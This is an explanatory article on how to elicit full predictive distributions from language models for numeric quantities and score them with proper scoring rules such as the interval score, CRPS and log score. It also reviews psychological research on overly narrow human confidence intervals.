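# Eliciting full predictive distributions from language models for continuous quantities

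## What does it mean to ask a language model for a distribution?

A predictive distribution assigns a probability to every possible value of an unknown quantity, such as a price, a case count or a date. Weather services and central banks publish forecasts of this kind because users often need to know how far off the central estimate may be. Large language models, which are programs that learn to predict how a text continues, usually answer the same sorts of questions with one number. Researchers have tried several methods of obtaining the full distribution from these models, and the methods do not always give the same result.

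Suppose an analyst who knows a firm is asked how many units it will deliver next quarter. The analyst expects about 100 thousand, would find 92 or 108 thousand quite ordinary, and would be surprised by anything below 80 thousand or above 120 thousand. A normal distribution with a mean of 100 thousand and a standard deviation of 12 thousand captures this belief well. The analyst can write this belief down in at least five ways.

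| Form | What the analyst writes (thousands of units) |
|---|---|
| Point | 100 |
| 90% interval | 80 to 120 |
| Five quantiles | 5%: 80; 25%: 92; 50%: 100; 75%: 108; 95%: 120 |
| Centre with a spread | mean 100, standard deviation 12 |
| Samples | 97, 112, 88, 104, 121, 93, 101, 79, 108, 99 |

Every row describes the same belief, but some rows leave out more of it than others. The point estimate omits the spread. The interval doesn't show how far outside it the value might fall, so a miss could mean 121 or 300. A mean and a standard deviation determine the whole distribution only if the analyst also specifies its shape. The ten samples have a mean of 100.2 and a standard deviation of 12.1, which are closer to the distribution's own values than ten draws usually get.

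All five forms are based on the cumulative distribution function (CDF), which gives the probability *F*(*x*) that the quantity is at or below each value *x*. Here *F*(100) is 0.5 and *F*(112) is 0.84. A quantile is the value at which the CDF reaches a given probability. The analyst's p90 is about 115, meaning that deliveries have a 90% chance of not exceeding that value. A prediction interval has a lower and an upper bound that should contain the true value with a stated probability, called its nominal level. The interval from 80 to 120 runs from p5 to p95, so its nominal level is 90%.

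Suppose the firm then delivers 127 thousand. The analyst's interval missed, but 90% intervals should miss about one time in ten, so one quarter is not enough to judge the forecast. Coverage is the share of intervals, over many questions, that contain the true value. If 180 of the analyst's 200 intervals contain it, coverage is 90%, which matches the nominal level. If only 126 do, coverage is 63% and the analyst is overconfident. Calibration is the broader requirement that stated probabilities agree with observed frequencies wherever one checks them. In *OpenEstimate*, a set of estimation questions for language models, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) cut each predicted distribution into four equally probable parts and counted how often the true value fell in each. For a calibrated forecaster, it would fall in each part 25% of the time.

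Calibration is not enough by itself. A model that always answers "minus infinity to plus infinity" has perfect coverage, as Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) point out in *QuantSightBench*. A forecast should also be sharp, meaning that its distribution or interval is narrow, and scoring rules assess calibration and sharpness together.

A yes/no forecast gives only one point on the CDF, and a decision about how much can depend on any of the others. Suppose the firm must book lorries in advance, and each thousand units of capacity it lacks costs it 9, while each thousand it leaves empty costs 1. If it has booked *q* so far, one more thousand saves 9 with probability 1 − *F*(*q*) and wastes 1 with probability *F*(*q*). The firm should therefore keep booking until *F*(*q*) reaches 0.9, which happens at the analyst's p90, about 115 thousand. If the firm had asked only whether deliveries would exceed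 110 thousand, the analyst would have answered 20%. A rival whose belief is centred at 85 thousand with a standard deviation of 30 thousand would have given the same answer, but the rival's p90 is 123 thousand. Qin and Andriushchenko make the same complaint about existing tests of forecasting models, which mostly use yes/no or multiple-choice questions. Their own questions include the size of the silver market's supply deficit in 2025, where knowing only that there will be a deficit is of little help.

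### Where a model's distribution might be

A language model produces text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a digit or a group of digits. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then picks one in what *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* (Keeling and Street, 2024) describes as a weighted lottery, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model produces numbers the same way. Llama-2-7B, for instance, writes each digit as a separate token. *Beyond Token-level Supervision* (2025) describes this as sorting into bins in several steps, with each new token refining the prediction. In ordinary text, however, a leading 9 may turn into 9, 97 or 970, so the size of the number can remain undetermined until the model stops writing digits.

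Those probabilities multiply. If a model answers in thousands, its probability of answering 97 might be

P(9) × P(7 after 9) × P(stop after 97) = 0.30 × 0.11 × 0.98 ≈ 0.032,

which is roughly what the analyst's bell curve gives to 97. The stopping term looks like a technicality but is essential. "10" is also how 100, 101 and the rest up to 109 begin, so a tally without that term would credit a delivery of ten thousand units with some 30% of the analyst's probability. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, used this method to compute the probability of every whole number up to 100 when a model is asked for a random one, adding together the spellings with and without a leading space. Nor does the digit-by-digit route restrict the shape of the result much. *Decoding-based Regression* (2025) argues that strings of number tokens can approximate any numeric distribution.

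"The model's distribution" might mean three things. The model can write one out, as the analyst did, which gives its stated distribution. Someone can ask it the same question a hundred times and collect the answers, which gives a sampled distribution. Someone with access to the token probabilities can multiply them to get the distribution they imply. Keeling and Street describe the same three routes for simple propositions, such as whether David Fincher directed *Fight Club*.

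If a model answers immediately and its tokens are sampled from its unaltered probabilities, the frequencies of repeated answers converge to the distribution those probabilities imply. But users can change how tokens are sampled. The temperature setting sharpens or flattens the probabilities, and other settings discard unlikely tokens. Keeling and Street note that a strict enough cut-off would make the answers highly consistent whatever the model's original probabilities were.

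Written reasoning creates another difference between the two. Many current models work through a problem at length before they answer. Imagine five runs whose reasoning ends at 88, 95, 100, 104 and 113, each of which then writes its own figure with probability 0.99. The token probabilities at the end of any single run show near-certainty, but the five answers have a standard deviation of about 9. Computing the distribution of answers from token probabilities would require averaging over every line of reasoning the model might have followed, and there are far too many to list. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) reports this kind of inflated confidence in models that handle images as well as text. As the reasoning went on, the probability of the final answer rose at almost the same rate whether the answer was right or wrong.

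The stated distribution is less directly tied to the model's probabilities for the number itself. When a model writes "80 to 120", it also draws those digits from next-token probabilities, but they are conditioned on a request for an interval rather than a number. The model doesn't have to derive the interval from the quantiles of the answers it would have given if asked for a number. If asked again, it may answer "85 to 115". The three distributions can therefore differ, and in experiments they often do.

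In the simplest cases, the prompt supplies the distribution. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) gave GPT-4o a target of 70% A and 30% B. The model stated those percentages when prompted to describe the distribution, but returned A in all 200 calls when prompted for one draw at a time. *Sample What You Say* (Arabi, Smith and Yadav, 2026) examined the token probabilities of a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, for a coin with a 0.005 chance of heads. The model put 0.678 on heads, although for most common families of distribution it could name the family and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time. The stated distribution is clearly better in these tests, but the model only had to repeat or rework information from the prompt.

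When the answer has to come from the model's own knowledge, the order can reverse. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) asked GPT-4o-mini for estimates to the nearest power of ten, such as the number of pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The model's stated 90% intervals contained the answer 63% of the time, while intervals built from its token probabilities did so 85% of the time. But at the 90% level the token-probability intervals did worse on a score that penalises width as well as misses, so their advantage is less clear than the coverage figures suggest. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) found that on multiple-choice questions in seven languages, token probabilities were the best calibrated, then repeated answers, then stated percentages. *Self-reflective Uncertainties* (Kirchhof,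 Füger and colleagues, 2025) found that even reasoning models were poor at describing the range of their own answers, unless the procedure first drew a batch of answers and then summarised them.

Several of these models are now small or old, so the size of the gaps may well have changed, but the reason to expect them still holds.

Keeling and Street doubt that any of the three is a reliable guide to what the model believes, even supposing that models have degrees of belief. One of their reasons is fairly strong in the case of numbers: token probabilities apply to strings of text, and "100,000", "100 thousand" and "about a hundred thousand" are different strings for one quantity. Forecasting doesn't require an answer to this question, because a calibrated and sharp distribution is useful to the firm booking lorries whichever of the three it is and whether or not it counts as a belief.

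### Uncertainty about what?

A request for a distribution also has to make clear what is uncertain. The firm's deliveries last quarter are already fixed, and its accountants know the number, though the analyst may not. Looking it up can remove all of the analyst's uncertainty. For next quarter's deliveries, research still leaves the uncertainty that comes from future strikes, weather and orders. The two benchmarks each cover one of these cases. Renda and colleagues ask about existing facts, mostly averages for narrow groups within public datasets, which models are unlikely to have seen in print. Qin and Andriushchenko use questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, and test only models whose documented knowledge ends before then. In both cases the quantity has, or will have, one true value, and the distribution describes the forecaster's uncertainty about it.

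Uncertainty about an average is easy to confuse with variation between individuals. Deseret News (2025), citing a federal survey, reported that American men aged 20 or over weighed 199 pounds on average between August 2021 and August 2023. Suppose that men's weights have a standard deviation of 45 pounds and that the survey weighed 2,500 men chosen at random. The standard error of the average, which measures how far a sample's average tends to fall from the population's, is then 45/√2,500, or 0.9 pounds. A 90% interval for the average therefore runs from about 197.5 to 200.5 pounds. If weights followed a bell curve, the middle 90% of men would weigh between about 125 and 273 pounds, a range about fifty times as wide. The CDC, the US public health agency, includes both kinds of spread in its body weight tables, giving the standard error of the mean and percentiles across people.

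A model that answers from memory may also recall the wrong survey, but this adds little uncertainty, since the CDC's *Body Measurements* page gives 199.8 pounds for 2015–2018. An interval that reflects the model's uncertainty might be a few pounds wide, or perhaps ten if the model remembers the figure poorly, but not 148 pounds.

A model that mistakenly gave the spread of individuals whenever someone asked for an average would have coverage close to 100%, so anyone who checked only coverage would think it cautious. Renda and colleagues guard against this by asking in their prompts for uncertainty about the population figure, "not the variation across individual observations". The opposite mistake is worse for anyone relying on the answer. If the question is what one randomly chosen man will weigh, and the model gives the interval for the average, that interval will contain the weights of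 fewer than 3% of men.

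## How is a predictive distribution scored?

Coverage alone is a poor score because a forecaster can reach any coverage target without knowing anything about the questions. Suppose a contest rewards 90% coverage over 200 questions about firms' deliveries. A contestant could answer 180 with "zero to a trillion" and the other 20 with "minus two to minus one". Coverage would be exactly 90%, but none of the intervals would be useful.

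Checking the average width as well would expose this contestant, but not every bad method. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) simulates a series in which the current value determines how uncertain the next one is, and compares ways of building 95% intervals over 100,000 steps. Intervals based on the true distribution of the next value covered it 95.01% of the time, with an average width of 4.00. Another method, designed to make the average width as small as possible, had 94.98% coverage and an average width of 3.79. It achieves the smaller width by shrinking the interval to a single point when the next value is most uncertain, which is when a user most needs a range. The interval score, which combines width with the size of any miss, was 9.55 for the true distribution and 10.64 for the other method, where lower is better.

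### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. Some authors treat the number as a reward and others as a penalty. In the formulas below it is a penalty, so lower is better. If a forecaster believes the distribution *Q* but reports *P*, let S(P, Q) be the score that the forecaster should expect. The rule is proper if

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q,

and strictly proper if the two sides are equal only when P and Q are the same. Under a proper rule, then, forecasters cannot expect to gain by reporting anything other than what they believe.

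Some natural-looking scores fail this test. One rewards a forecast with the probability density it gave to the outcome. The analyst from the earlier example believes that deliveries will be about 100 thousand, with a standard deviation of 12 thousand. Reporting this honestly gives an expected reward of 0.0235. Reporting the same mean with a standard deviation of 1 thousand raises the expected reward to 0.0331, so the analyst does better by pretending to be nearly certain. Another improper score adds the forecast's variance to the squared error of its mean. Any reported spread makes this score worse, so the best report is a single number.

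Gneiting and Raftery showed how much it matters whether a score is proper, using 16,015 forecasts of air pressure in the North American Pacific Northwest. Each forecast consisted of five computer simulations, and the actual errors were about 1.55 times as large as the spread of the simulations suggested. Gneiting and Raftery multiplied the spread by a range of factors and found the one that gave the best average under each score. The best factor was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper scores, but 0.05 under the density reward and 0.02 under a similar improper score. Anyone who relied on either of those two would have cut the spread by at least 95%, although it was already too small.

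### Quantiles and intervals

The proper score for a single quantile is the pinball loss. For a reported quantile *q* at level τ and an outcome *y*, it is

PL(q, y) = τ(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − τ)(q − y) if y < q.

At level 0.9, the pinball loss is 0.9 for each unit by which the outcome exceeds the quantile and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. The firm that books lorries faces costs of 9 and 1 for these errors, so its total cost is exactly ten times the pinball loss. With penalties of τ and 1 − τ per unit, the expected loss is lowest where *F*(*q*) = τ, which is why the loss is proper and why the firm should book up to p90. In *Quantile Regression with Large Language Models for Price Prediction*, Vedula, Dhyani and colleagues (2025) trained models to minimise this loss at 200 levels at once.

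An interval consists of two quantiles. If its nominal level is 1 − α, its lower bound *l* should be the quantile at α/2 and its upper bound *u* the quantile at 1 − α/2. The interval score is

IS(l, u, y) = (u − l) + (2/α) × max(l − y, 0) + (2/α) × max(y − u, 0).

Gneiting and Raftery trace the interval score back at least to Dunsmore (1968) and Winkler (1972). For a 90% interval, α is 0.1, so each unit by which the outcome falls outside the interval adds a penalty of 20.

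Suppose a more cautious colleague agrees with the analyst that 100 thousand is the best estimate, but has a standard deviation of 24 thousand. In thousands, the 90% intervals are roughly [80, 120] for the analyst and [60, 140] for the colleague. If the firm delivers 100 thousand, both intervals contain the outcome, so the scores are the widths, 40 and 80. If it delivers 130 thousand, the analyst's interval misses by 10 and scores 40 + 20 × 10 = 240, while the colleague's still scores 80.

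The interval score is 2/α times the sum of the pinball losses at the two bounds. When the outcome is inside the interval, the losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (α/2)(u − y), which add up to (α/2)(u − l). Multiplying by 2/α leaves the width, u − l. When the outcome is above u, the losses are (α/2)(y − l) and (1 − α/2)(y − u), which add up to (α/2)(u − l) + (y − u). Multiplying by 2/α gives the width plus the penalty. In the example, the analyst's losses for an outcome of 130 are 0.05 × 50 = 2.5 and 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. They add up to 12, and multiplying by 20 gives the same score of 240.

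The interval score therefore assumes that the forecaster has left equal probability on each side. A request for "a 90% interval" doesn't specify this, and the choice matters when the quantity is lopsided. For example, if a case count follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 100, the interval from p5 to p95 runs from about 5 to 300, but the shortest interval with a 90% chance of containing the count runs from 0 to 230. A forecaster who gives the shortest interval can expect a worse score, about 430 instead of 397, even though both intervals describe the same belief correctly. Changing the score doesn't solve this in general, because Brehmer and Gneiting proved that, for practically relevant classes of distributions, no scoring function makes the shortest interval the best report. They also proved that under mild conditions the interval score is the only suitable choice for intervals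 with equal tails. It is therefore safer for a prompt to ask for p5 and p95 by name.

### The continuous ranked probability score

An interval fixes only two points on the CDF. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits to Matheson and Winkler (1976), uses the whole curve:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{z ≥ y})² dz,

where 1{z ≥ y} equals 1 if *z* is at or above the outcome and 0 if it is below. Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2024), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, call it the most commonly used score for forecasts of this kind.

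The expression inside the integral is a Brier score, the squared difference between the probability given to a yes/no event and the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For each threshold *z*, the event is that the quantity is at or below *z*, and the forecast gave it probability *F*(*z*). Suppose the firm delivers 130 thousand. The analyst had given a probability of 0.80 to deliveries of 110 thousand or less, which did not happen, so the analyst's Brier score at that threshold is 0.64. The colleague had given it 0.66 and scores 0.44. At a threshold of 140 thousand, the analyst was almost certain that deliveries would be at or below it and scores practically 0, while the colleague scores 0.002. The CRPS is the integral of these scores over all thresholds. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, found that using the CRPS instead of the Brier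 score at a single threshold can reverse the ranking of language models.

For a normal forecast the integral has a closed form. With *z* now standing for (y − μ)/σ, it is

CRPS = σ [ z(2Φ(z) − 1) + 2φ(z) − 1/√π ],

where φ and Φ are the density and the CDF of the standard normal distribution. If the outcome is exactly 100, *z* is 0 and the score is 0.234σ, or 2.8 for the analyst and 5.6 for the colleague. If the outcome is 130, the analyst scores 23.3 and the colleague 18.9. The analyst does better whenever the outcome is within about 14 thousand of 100. *Infectious Disease Forecasting for Public Health* (2020) describes the general pattern: extra spread worsens the score of an unbiased forecast, but it can improve the score of a biased one.

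We can tell which of them had the better forecast from their average scores, but not from a single outcome. If deliveries follow the analyst's distribution, the analyst will average 6.8 and the colleague 7.9. If they follow the colleague's, the colleague will average 13.5 and the analyst 14.6. In both cases the true distribution has the better (lower) average, as strict properness requires.

The CRPS is also twice the pinball loss integrated over all quantile levels. To see this, take any value *z* below the outcome. Every quantile that lies below *z* misses the outcome by a distance that includes *z*, and each unit of that distance adds τ to its loss. These quantiles have levels from 0 to *F*(*z*), so the total at *z* is the integral of τ over that range, which is F(z)²/2. If *z* is above the outcome, the quantiles beyond it have levels from *F*(*z*) to 1 and each adds 1 − τ, which gives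 (1 − F(z))²/2. Both results are half the Brier score at *z*, and so

CRPS(F, y) = 2 ∫ PL(F⁻¹(τ), y) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1,

where F⁻¹(τ) is the quantile at level τ and PL is the pinball loss at that level.

This links the CRPS to practical decisions. The firm booking lorries cares about p90, and a firm with equal costs for booking too many and too few would care about the median. The CRPS gives all such levels equal weight. ECMWF, the European weather centre, defends a CRPS-based measure on similar grounds, saying it can be interpreted directly in terms of decisions. A user who knows the costs in advance can instead use the pinball loss at the one level that applies.

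It also means that a few quantiles are enough to approximate the CRPS. Merrill and colleagues asked models for p10, p25, p50, p75 and p90 and joined them with straight lines to obtain a CDF. A cruder method is to double the average of the five pinball losses. For an outcome of 130, this gives 23.5 for the analyst (the exact score is 23.3) and 17.2 for the colleague (the exact score is 18.9). The five quantiles don't show the shape of the distribution below p10 or above p90, so computing a CRPS from them requires an assumption about the tails.

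A poor average CRPS can have more than one cause. Arnold and colleagues split the average into three parts, which measure miscalibration, how well the forecasts distinguish high outcomes from low ones, and how variable the outcomes are. This split helps identify what to fix. A model whose forecasts are informative but whose ranges are the wrong width may need only an adjustment, while a model that gives nearly the same forecast for every question lacks information.

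### Scoring a set of samples

Repeated sampling produces a list of numbers rather than a curve. Another formula for the CRPS suits this case:

CRPS(F, y) = E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where *X* and *X′* are independent draws from the forecast and E stands for the average. The first term is the typical distance from a draw to the outcome, and the second gives credit for honest spread. A forecast that consists of a single number has no spread, so its CRPS is the ordinary absolute error. Someone who had answered just "100" would score 0 if that were exactly right and 30 if the firm delivered 130 thousand. If the analyst's belief is correct, that answer will average 9.6, compared with 6.8 for the full distribution.

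With *m* draws, the obvious estimate replaces both averages with averages over the sample:

(1/m) Σ |xᵢ − y| − (1/(2m²)) Σ |xᵢ − xⱼ|,

where the second sum runs over all pairs. But *m* of those m² pairs match a draw with itself, at a distance of zero, so the estimate understates the spread and the score comes out too high. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size*, proved that the average excess is E|X − X′|/(2m). The fair version of the score removes it by dividing the second sum by 2m(m − 1) instead of 2m². It needs at least two draws, and it is now a standard tool: Park, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rule-based Diffusion for Probabilistic Weather Forecasting*, use it in training.

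The analyst's ten samples from the earlier table show the size of the correction. Their average distance from an outcome of 130 is 29.8. The uncorrected formula subtracts 6.4 and gives 23.4, while the fair one subtracts 7.2 and gives 22.6. The uncorrected score is nearer the exact 23.3 here by chance, because a score from ten draws can easily be off by this much in either direction. Over many sets of ten, however, the uncorrected score would be 0.68 too high on average, while the fair score would match the exact value on average.

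The excess of 0.68 would be larger for a wider distribution, so the uncorrected score favours overconfidence. Ferro's *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts* gives the example of an event with a 25% chance. If each forecast consists of two yes/no draws, the uncorrected Brier score is best, on average, for a forecaster who never draws a yes. The CRPS has the same flaw. Suppose a quantity follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 12, and a model draws five samples from a normal distribution with the right mean. The expected uncorrected score is best when the model's standard deviation is 8.2. With ten draws the best value is 9.9, and with a hundred it is 11.8. Comparing models on only a handful of samples per question, without the correction, therefore favours models whose answers vary too little.

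The correction is right only if the numbers are random draws, as answers to separate, identical requests are. A model that writes ten "possible values" in one answer may have spaced them to cover its range, as if they were p5, p15 and so on up to p95. Ferro notes that the uncorrected formula is appropriate for numbers with that meaning, so an evaluator has to decide what the list represents before scoring it.

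### How the scores treat a confident miss

The log score is the main alternative to the CRPS. As a penalty, it is minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the outcome. Gneiting gives the formula for a normal forecast:

−log f(y) = ½ ln(2πσ²) + (y − μ)²/(2σ²).

The penalty for a miss grows with the square of the miss, whereas the CRPS grows in proportion to the miss far from the centre. The table adds a third outcome, 200 thousand, to show this difference. Each cell gives the analyst's score first, then the colleague's.

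| Score (lower is better) | Outcome 100 | Outcome 130 | Outcome 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinball loss at p90 | 1.5 / 3.1 | 13.2 / 0.1 | 76.2 / 62.3 |
| Interval score, 90% | 40 / 80 | 240 / 80 | 1,640 / 1,280 |
| CRPS | 2.8 / 5.6 | 23.3 / 18.9 | 93.2 / 86.5 |
| Log score | 3.4 / 4.1 | 6.5 / 4.9 | 38.1 / 12.8 |

If the outcome is 200 thousand, both forecasts are badly wrong, and their CRPS values are within 8% of each other. Their log scores differ by 25, because the colleague's forecast gave the outcome about a hundred billion times as much density as the analyst's did. If a forecast gives the outcome zero density, its log score is infinite, and one such forecast makes the average over a test infinite too.

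*Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2020) notes that the CRPS can seem lenient in some settings and that whether an extreme penalty is needed depends on the application. If rare surprises could ruin the user, the score should heavily penalise a forecaster who ruled one out. If the errors come from a few careless or badly parsed answers, the log score mostly measures those. In the air-pressure study, the CRPS was best when the forecasts were widened by a factor of 1.62, and the log score was best at a factor of 2.41. Gneiting and Raftery attribute the larger factor to occasions when the five simulations nearly coincided, which the log score penalised harshly unless the factor was large. Both scores are proper, so they would agree on a perfect forecast, but they can rank imperfect ones differently.

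Another disagreement is whether a near miss deserves credit. Suppose two models each give 10% to the correct answer, 117, but the first puts the remaining 90% on 118 and the second puts it on 500. Their log scores are the same, because the log score depends only on the probability given to what happened. The statistician José Bernardo defended this property in 1979, arguing that only this probability should count when judging a scientist's conclusions. The first model gets a much better CRPS. This seems more sensible for someone booking lorries or ordering stock, since 118 would have been nearly as good as 117.

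The log score also has practical problems for language models. A list of samples has no density, so an evaluator has to assume a shape, such as a normal curve, to compute the score. *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score* (2014), which uses another name for the log score, found that the number of samples biases a score computed this way, so it needs a correction. Forecasters can also exploit rounded quantities. Deaths are whole numbers and many prices end in 99, so a forecaster can place a very narrow spike of density on each likely value and improve the score almost without limit. Gneiting and Raftery report that this problem came up in a 2005 forecasting competition. Scoring the probabilities of the possible values instead of a density prevents it, as does using the CRPS.

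### Quantities of very different sizes

The CRPS is in the units of the quantity, so it is easy to interpret for one question but unreliable when averaged over many. The benchmark by Qin and Andriushchenko includes a silver deficit of 117.6 (in millions of ounces) and a climate finance commitment of 300 (in billions of dollars). If a model has a CRPS of 20 on both questions, they count equally in the average. If the commitment were recorded in dollars instead of billions of dollars, the same forecast would score 20 billion, and the silver question would have no visible effect on the average. The interval score and the pinball loss have the same weakness.

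Taking logarithms is one remedy. Qin and Andriushchenko replace *l*, *u* and *y* in the interval score with their logarithms and average the result over all questions, which they call the mean log interval score:

MLIS = average of [ ln(u/l) + (2/α) × max(ln(l/y), 0) + (2/α) × max(ln(y/u), 0) ].

Only ratios matter now, so [80, 120] gets the same score in thousands as in billions. For an outcome of 100, the analyst's interval scores 0.41 and the colleague's 0.85. For 130, the scores are 2.01 and 0.85. The score remains proper because taking logarithms preserves order, so the p95 of the logarithm is the logarithm of the p95. Epstein and colleagues reach a similar result by asking for answers as powers of ten and scoring the exponents, so missing by a factor of ten adds 20 points to the score of a 90% interval. On this score, GPT-4o-mini's token-probability intervals did worse than its stated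 ones, with 33.3 against 27.9.

Logarithms don't exist for zero or negative numbers, however, which rules out profits, growth rates and temperatures in degrees Celsius. Even if the outcome is positive, a sensible interval such as "0 to 5 deaths" becomes infinitely wide. Adding 1 to every value before taking logarithms allows zeros, but it makes the score depend on the units again. Logarithms also give small values a lot of weight, because the difference between one case and two becomes as large as that between 1,000 and 2,000. *Phenomenological forecasting of disease incidence using heteroskedastic Gaussian processes* (2017) found this problem with weekly dengue cases and preferred square roots, which compress large values less and work for zero. With square roots, the score still depends on the units, though less. Neither method suits dates, because the logarithms of 2027 and 2030 are almost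 equal and would differ more in a calendar that started later.

Each score can also be divided by some measure of size, but it matters whether that measure depends on the outcome. Dividing by the true value makes the score improper. Suppose a quantity is equally likely to be 50 or 200. Dividing by the outcome gives the case of 50 four times the weight of the other, so the forecaster's best report is 80% for 50 and 20% for 200. The score would reward models for forecasting too low, and it would be undefined whenever the true value was zero.

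Dividing scores by a measure of size that is fixed before the outcome is known avoids this problem, because every possible score on a question is then scaled by the same constant. Merrill and colleagues divide by the scale of each series in their test on hyperinflation, where prices differ enormously between episodes. This method needs past data, which a one-off question may not have. If a series has barely moved, its scale can also be so small that dividing by it makes that question dominate the average.

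Skill scores make the comparison with a reference forecast, such as the historical distribution of the quantity:

skill = 1 − (model's average CRPS) / (reference's average CRPS).

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, a forecast no better than the reference has 0, and a worse one has a negative skill. ECMWF uses such a score as one of its headline measures, and Vedula and colleagues use one for prices. Large quantities still dominate both averages because they are taken before dividing, so this version suits a set of questions about similar things. Computing the ratio for each question and then averaging puts the questions on a comparable scale, but each divisor is then the reference's score on a single question, which depends on the outcome, so the problem with dividing by the true value returns. If the reference happens to be almost exactly right, even a good forecast can also get an enormous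 negative skill. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying score is proper. For yes/no forecasts, they cite a 1973 result by the meteorologist Allan Murphy that the gain from dishonest reporting becomes negligible as the number of forecasts grows.

An obvious reference forecast seldom exists for a language model benchmark with a thousand unrelated questions. An evaluator can construct one, for instance from the forecasts of a simple model, but the skill score then depends on how good that model is at each topic.

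The log score avoids the problem of units when we compare forecasters on the same questions. Changing from thousands of units to single units divides every density by 1,000, which adds 6.9 to both the analyst's and the colleague's scores. The difference between their scores for an outcome of 130 is therefore still 1.65. A few questions can still decide the average, but this will be because a forecaster was confident and wrong on them, not because they involve large numbers.

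## Why are people's ranges too narrow, and does the form of the question help?

Psychologists have studied people's ranges for decades, typically by asking participants for a 90% interval for each of several quantities, such as the length of the Nile. Moore and Healy (2008) report in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* that these intervals contain the right answer less than half the time. They call this kind of overconfidence overprecision, to distinguish it from overrating one's own performance.

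Alpert and Raiffa (1982) asked people for the 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles of ten quantities. So many true values fell below the 1st percentile or above the 99th that they urged participants to spread their extreme percentiles further apart. Russo and Schoemaker (1992) found the same overconfidence among managers who answered questions about their own industries. People's 90% intervals typically contain the answer about 50% of the time (Klayman, Soll and colleagues, 1999, cited in Haran's dissertation).

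This is a large shortfall. The analyst in the earlier example put p25 at 92 thousand and p75 at 108 thousand. An analyst this overconfident would present that range as a 90% interval. If the distribution is bell-shaped, a correct 90% interval would be about 2.4 times as wide.

People's ranges could look too narrow partly because of the choice of questions, since a quiz full of surprising answers would make anyone look overconfident. Later experiments avoided this problem by drawing countries or cities at random from a full list, and people's ranges were still too narrow.

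People are much better calibrated when they don't have to produce a range. Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003), in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*, reproduce a comparison in which participants who chose between two answers and stated their probability of being right showed almost no overconfidence, while those who produced intervals showed a great deal. Even intervals that people called 100% certain often contained only about 40% of the true values. If calibration depends this much on how people are asked to express the same knowledge, a better question might solve much of the problem.

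### Asking for each bound separately

An 80% interval runs from p10 to p90, so a person can give it as a single range or as two separate bounds. Soll and Klayman (2004) compared the two methods. Some participants gave a range that they were 80% sure contained the answer. Others gave one number that they were 90% sure was too low and another that they were 90% sure was too high. A third version also asked for the median. All three should produce the same interval, but participants who gave separate bounds were somewhat less overconfident, and asking for the median helped too. Soll and Klayman suggest that each extra question prompts people to search their memory again, and that they may find different evidence when they do.

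Asking for each bound separately helps only a little, and not always. Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010), in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*, asked 103 residents of Pittsburgh to predict the city's high temperature one month later. Participants gave a 90% interval in one step and also gave p5 and p95 separately. Both kinds of interval contained the outcome 74% of the time, although the separate bounds were 33°F apart on average and the one-step bounds only 24°F. Haran and colleagues attribute the larger average to eight very wide answers, which didn't improve the coverage of the other participants' intervals.

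Jain and colleagues (2013) instead split the forecast into steps, asking some MBA students to predict three financial indicators one, two and then three months ahead, and others to predict only the third month. The students who predicted the earlier months first gave wider 90% intervals, perhaps because doing so reminded them that uncertainty grows with time.

### Producing an interval and judging one

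A questioner can also supply the interval and ask how likely it is to contain the answer. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) did this with intervals that other participants had produced at the 90% level, and people gave those intervals probabilities well below 90%. The title of their paper, *When 90% confidence intervals are 50% certain*, indicates the size of the gap.

Hansson and colleagues explain the gap with a model of how people use their memory. Suppose someone has to estimate the population of Burma without knowing it. The person remembers that Burma is in Asia, recalls the populations of a few other Asian countries, and treats this small sample as the full set. To produce a 50% interval, the person reports the sample's 25th and 75th percentiles. To judge how likely it is that Burma has between 25 and 60 million people, the person uses the share of recalled countries in that range, so if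 one in four is, the answer is 25%.

The person recalls countries in the same unbiased way for both tasks, but the small sample harms only the interval they produce. The share of a random sample that falls inside a given interval matches the population's share on average, however small the sample is. But a small sample usually has less spread than the population, and its centre may also be off. With four values from a bell curve, the 50% interval covers only 39% of the population even when the sample's mean is right. When the mean can also be wrong, coverage falls to 34%.

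Someone who is asked for an interval certain to contain Burma's population, and who recalls three other countries, would report the smallest and largest of those three populations. Burma is equally likely to have any of the four ranks, and it lies outside the interval if it ranks first or fourth, so the "100%" interval has a 50% chance of containing the answer. Hansson and colleagues also got 50% when they simulated the model on a list of 188 countries. With seven recalled countries, the chance rises to 75%. The 40% coverage in experiments would correspond to people recalling only two or three examples.

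They then tested the model's prediction on 40 students. Twenty each produced intervals for 120 randomly chosen countries, at the 50%, 75% and 100% levels. The other twenty judged how likely those same intervals were to contain the true value. As predicted, overconfidence was much greater in the produced intervals than in the judgments. In two experiments reported in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) found that judging the intervals "almost abolished" the overconfidence. This explanation depends on how few examples people recall, so it gives little reason to expect the same of language models, which need to be tested separately.

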